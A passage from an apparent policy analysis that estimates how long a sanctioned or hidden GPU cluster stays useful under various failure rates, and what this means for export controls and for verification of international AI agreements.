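The two-to-six-year estimate comes from the rows for 9 and 3 percent. Failing to swap parts would shorten the period more than any other change, but it is among the easiest to avoid, since the technicians who built the cluster already know how to move a GPU. The permanent failure rate is the most important input that the owner can't control.

If 6 percent of GPUs fail each year, about 5,000 smuggled replacements a year would keep 84,000 working indefinitely. Even Epoch AI's lowest estimate of smuggling into China is far larger, so a determined owner might well obtain that many.

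#### The case for a shorter life

The failure rates come from well-supported clusters whose GPUs were mostly only a few years old. According to Tom's Hardware, GPUs probably fail more often as they age. Newer models may also be less durable. Gil Luria, a financial analyst quoted by SpaceDaily, believes AI processors fail more often than earlier ones because they run so hot. Titan shows that even a GPU with a good early record can have a hidden defect that its owner can't repair without the maker. With 9 percent failures and a 20 percent reserve, the cluster could run a job on 80,000 GPUs for only five months.

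This case is weaker when it relies on the claim that GPUs last one to three years. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* says technical analyses have "converged" on that figure, but supports this with the anonymous remark that Google disputes. BGR's *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans* uses the same remark, so it isn't independent evidence, and adds an upper limit of five years for GPUs that are used less.

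#### The case for a longer life

The indirect evidence from Delta and Lablup suggests that 1 to 2 percent of GPUs fail permanently each year. According to Goedecke, the head of Amazon's cloud business claimed in February 2026 that it had never retired an A100 server. Fortune (2025) reports that Google has eight-year-old processors of its own design running at full utilisation. Neither company has disclosed how many processors it has replaced, so both claims are better evidence that some processors can last this long than that most do.

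A sanctioned owner would also try harder than Amazon to repair a broken GPU. If 3 percent of GPUs failed each year and workshops repaired 40 percent of those, the owner could run a job on 80,000 GPUs for almost ten years. That would require ageing to have only a mild effect for longer than any public record of a large GPU cluster covers.

One expert quoted in *The big wrinkle in the multitrillion-dollar AI buildout* (2025) expects AI chips to break down after about five to ten years of use. If half the GPUs had failed by then, a constant failure rate would be 7 to 14 percent a year. A rate that started lower and rose with age would fit both this forecast and the low failure counts from newer clusters.

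### Compared with the length of a training run

Denying spare parts and servicing would not stop a training run already under way. During a six-month run, the cluster would lose about 3 percent of its GPUs at a failure rate of 6 percent a year, and 11 percent at Titan's peak rate. The owner could finish the run on the remaining GPUs and start another.

If the cluster lost 6 percent of its remaining GPUs each year, it could complete seven consecutive six-month runs before it fell to 80 percent of its original number. Over ten years it would do about as much computing as an intact cluster does in seven and a half, not counting time lost to interruptions. At full size, its H100s could repeat Meta's 54-day Llama 3 run in about nine days if they worked as efficiently as those in Meta's smaller cluster. With half of them gone, the run would take about 18 days.

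A government that wanted to stop a particular model from being trained would therefore have to act before the owner had the GPUs. Denying parts afterwards mainly limits how many large models the owner can train in later years.

### Rivals' machines grow faster than the cluster shrinks

For an owner who competes with unrestricted companies, falling behind the leading machine is a more urgent problem than breakage. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) put the power demand of the leading machine in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, at about 300 megawatts. If past trends continue, the leading machine in June 2030 will have 2 million chips and need 9 gigawatts, which means power demand will almost double each year. Computing per watt also grows by a factor of 1.34 a year, so the leading machine's performance grows by a factor of about 2.6 a year.

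The table shows what happens to a cluster that matches the leading machine on the day of the cutoff.

| Years after the cutoff | Share of original GPUs working, 6% failures | Computing power relative to the leading machine |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94% | 37% |
| 2 | 89% | 14% |
| 3 | 84% | 5% |
| 4 | 79% | 2% |

Rivals' growth causes almost all of the relative decline. Even with no failures, the cluster would fall to half the leader's performance in about nine months. Growth this fast may not continue, since it would require 9 gigawatts, as much power as nine nuclear reactors produce. But even if the leader's performance only doubled every two years, that growth would reduce the cluster's relative performance several times faster than 6 percent failures would.

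The market for used chips shows the same effect. In SpaceDaily, Luria estimates that a chip is worth only 10 to 15 percent of its original price after three or four years. In *The big wrinkle*, David Bader thinks a GPU is useful for training AI models for 18 to 24 months and can then answer users' requests for around five more years. A sanctioned owner's GPUs do the same work as before, even when their resale value is low.

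Software can make old GPUs more useful. Nvidia argues that its CUDA software lets customers get better performance from chips they already own. A sanctioned owner might lose access to those improvements, although copies would probably leak. Better training methods also help, and many are published.

How much the growth of rivals matters depends on the purpose of the sanctions. If the aim is to stay ahead, export controls on new chips achieve most of that within a year or two, and denying spare parts adds little. If the aim is to prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, rivals' growth is irrelevant. The cluster remains a concern as long as enough of it works to train such a model, and better training methods could make it more dangerous even as it shrinks.

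### What proposals for AI agreements assume

Proposals for international limits on AI rarely include an estimate of how long chips will last. Koopmanschap and Barten sort the measures in eight proposals into categories, and none of the categories covers chips wearing out. They point out that if no new chips can escape monitoring, inspectors need to search for hidden ones only when the agreement begins. Any chips the inspectors missed would then be a fixed stock, like the cluster in this model, although their owner might still get spare parts from monitored chips.

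If Anyone Builds It, a website with a draft treaty and commentary, describes the life cycle of AI chips as "typically only a few years" and therefore proposes looser rules for selling chips to member countries than for selling the machines that make them. That fits a chip's economic life better than its physical life. A country that bought 100,000 GPUs and then left the treaty would still have about 74,000 working after five years at a 6 percent annual failure rate. The distinction between chips and chipmaking machines is still sound, because a chip plant can keep producing new GPUs while a stock of GPUs can only shrink.

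Participants in the online discussion of AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China delay superintelligent AI until 2040, make conflicting assumptions about how long GPUs last. One proposes dismantling the whole chip supply chain. Another replies by imagining a secret project with 100,000 GPUs that is still running in 2040 and has improved its training methods by a factor of ten or a hundred since 2030. The first objects that GPUs "probably mostly break after about 5 years of use".

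After ten years, the secret project would still have 74 percent of its GPUs if 3 percent failed each year, 55 percent if 6 percent failed, and 41 percent if 9 percent failed. Expecting breakage to disable the project quickly is therefore probably too optimistic, unless GPUs wear out quickly after the first few years. Better methods could also outweigh the losses. Even if 23 percent of the remaining GPUs failed each year for the whole decade, a tenfold improvement in methods would roughly make up for it.

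*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a ban on training runs above 10^24 operations. The agreement might have to last for decades, longer than most of the hardware would at any of these failure rates, but its limit is so low that hardware failures would hardly help to enforce it. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), a paper on verifying rules about AI training, assumes that an H100 performs 10^15 operations a second without pause. At that speed, 32 H100s could reach the limit in a year. A hidden cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have to lose all but a few dozen before it could no longer break the rule, so attrition protects an agreement only against runs that need most of the hidden chips.

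An owner could also hide working chips from inspectors by reporting them as failed. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* proposes an international directory of who owns each chip, which owners would have to update when chips are damaged. If a large number were lost or destroyed beyond recognition, inspectors could investigate. Smaller losses are harder to judge because nobody knows the normal failure rate. An owner of 100,000 GPUs with a true annual failure rate of 3 percent could report 6 percent and divert about 3,000 working GPUs in a year, many times the draft agreement's limit. Inspectors could prevent this by asking to see every failed GPU and checking its serial number. Their records would also provide a count of permanent failures, which no operator has published.
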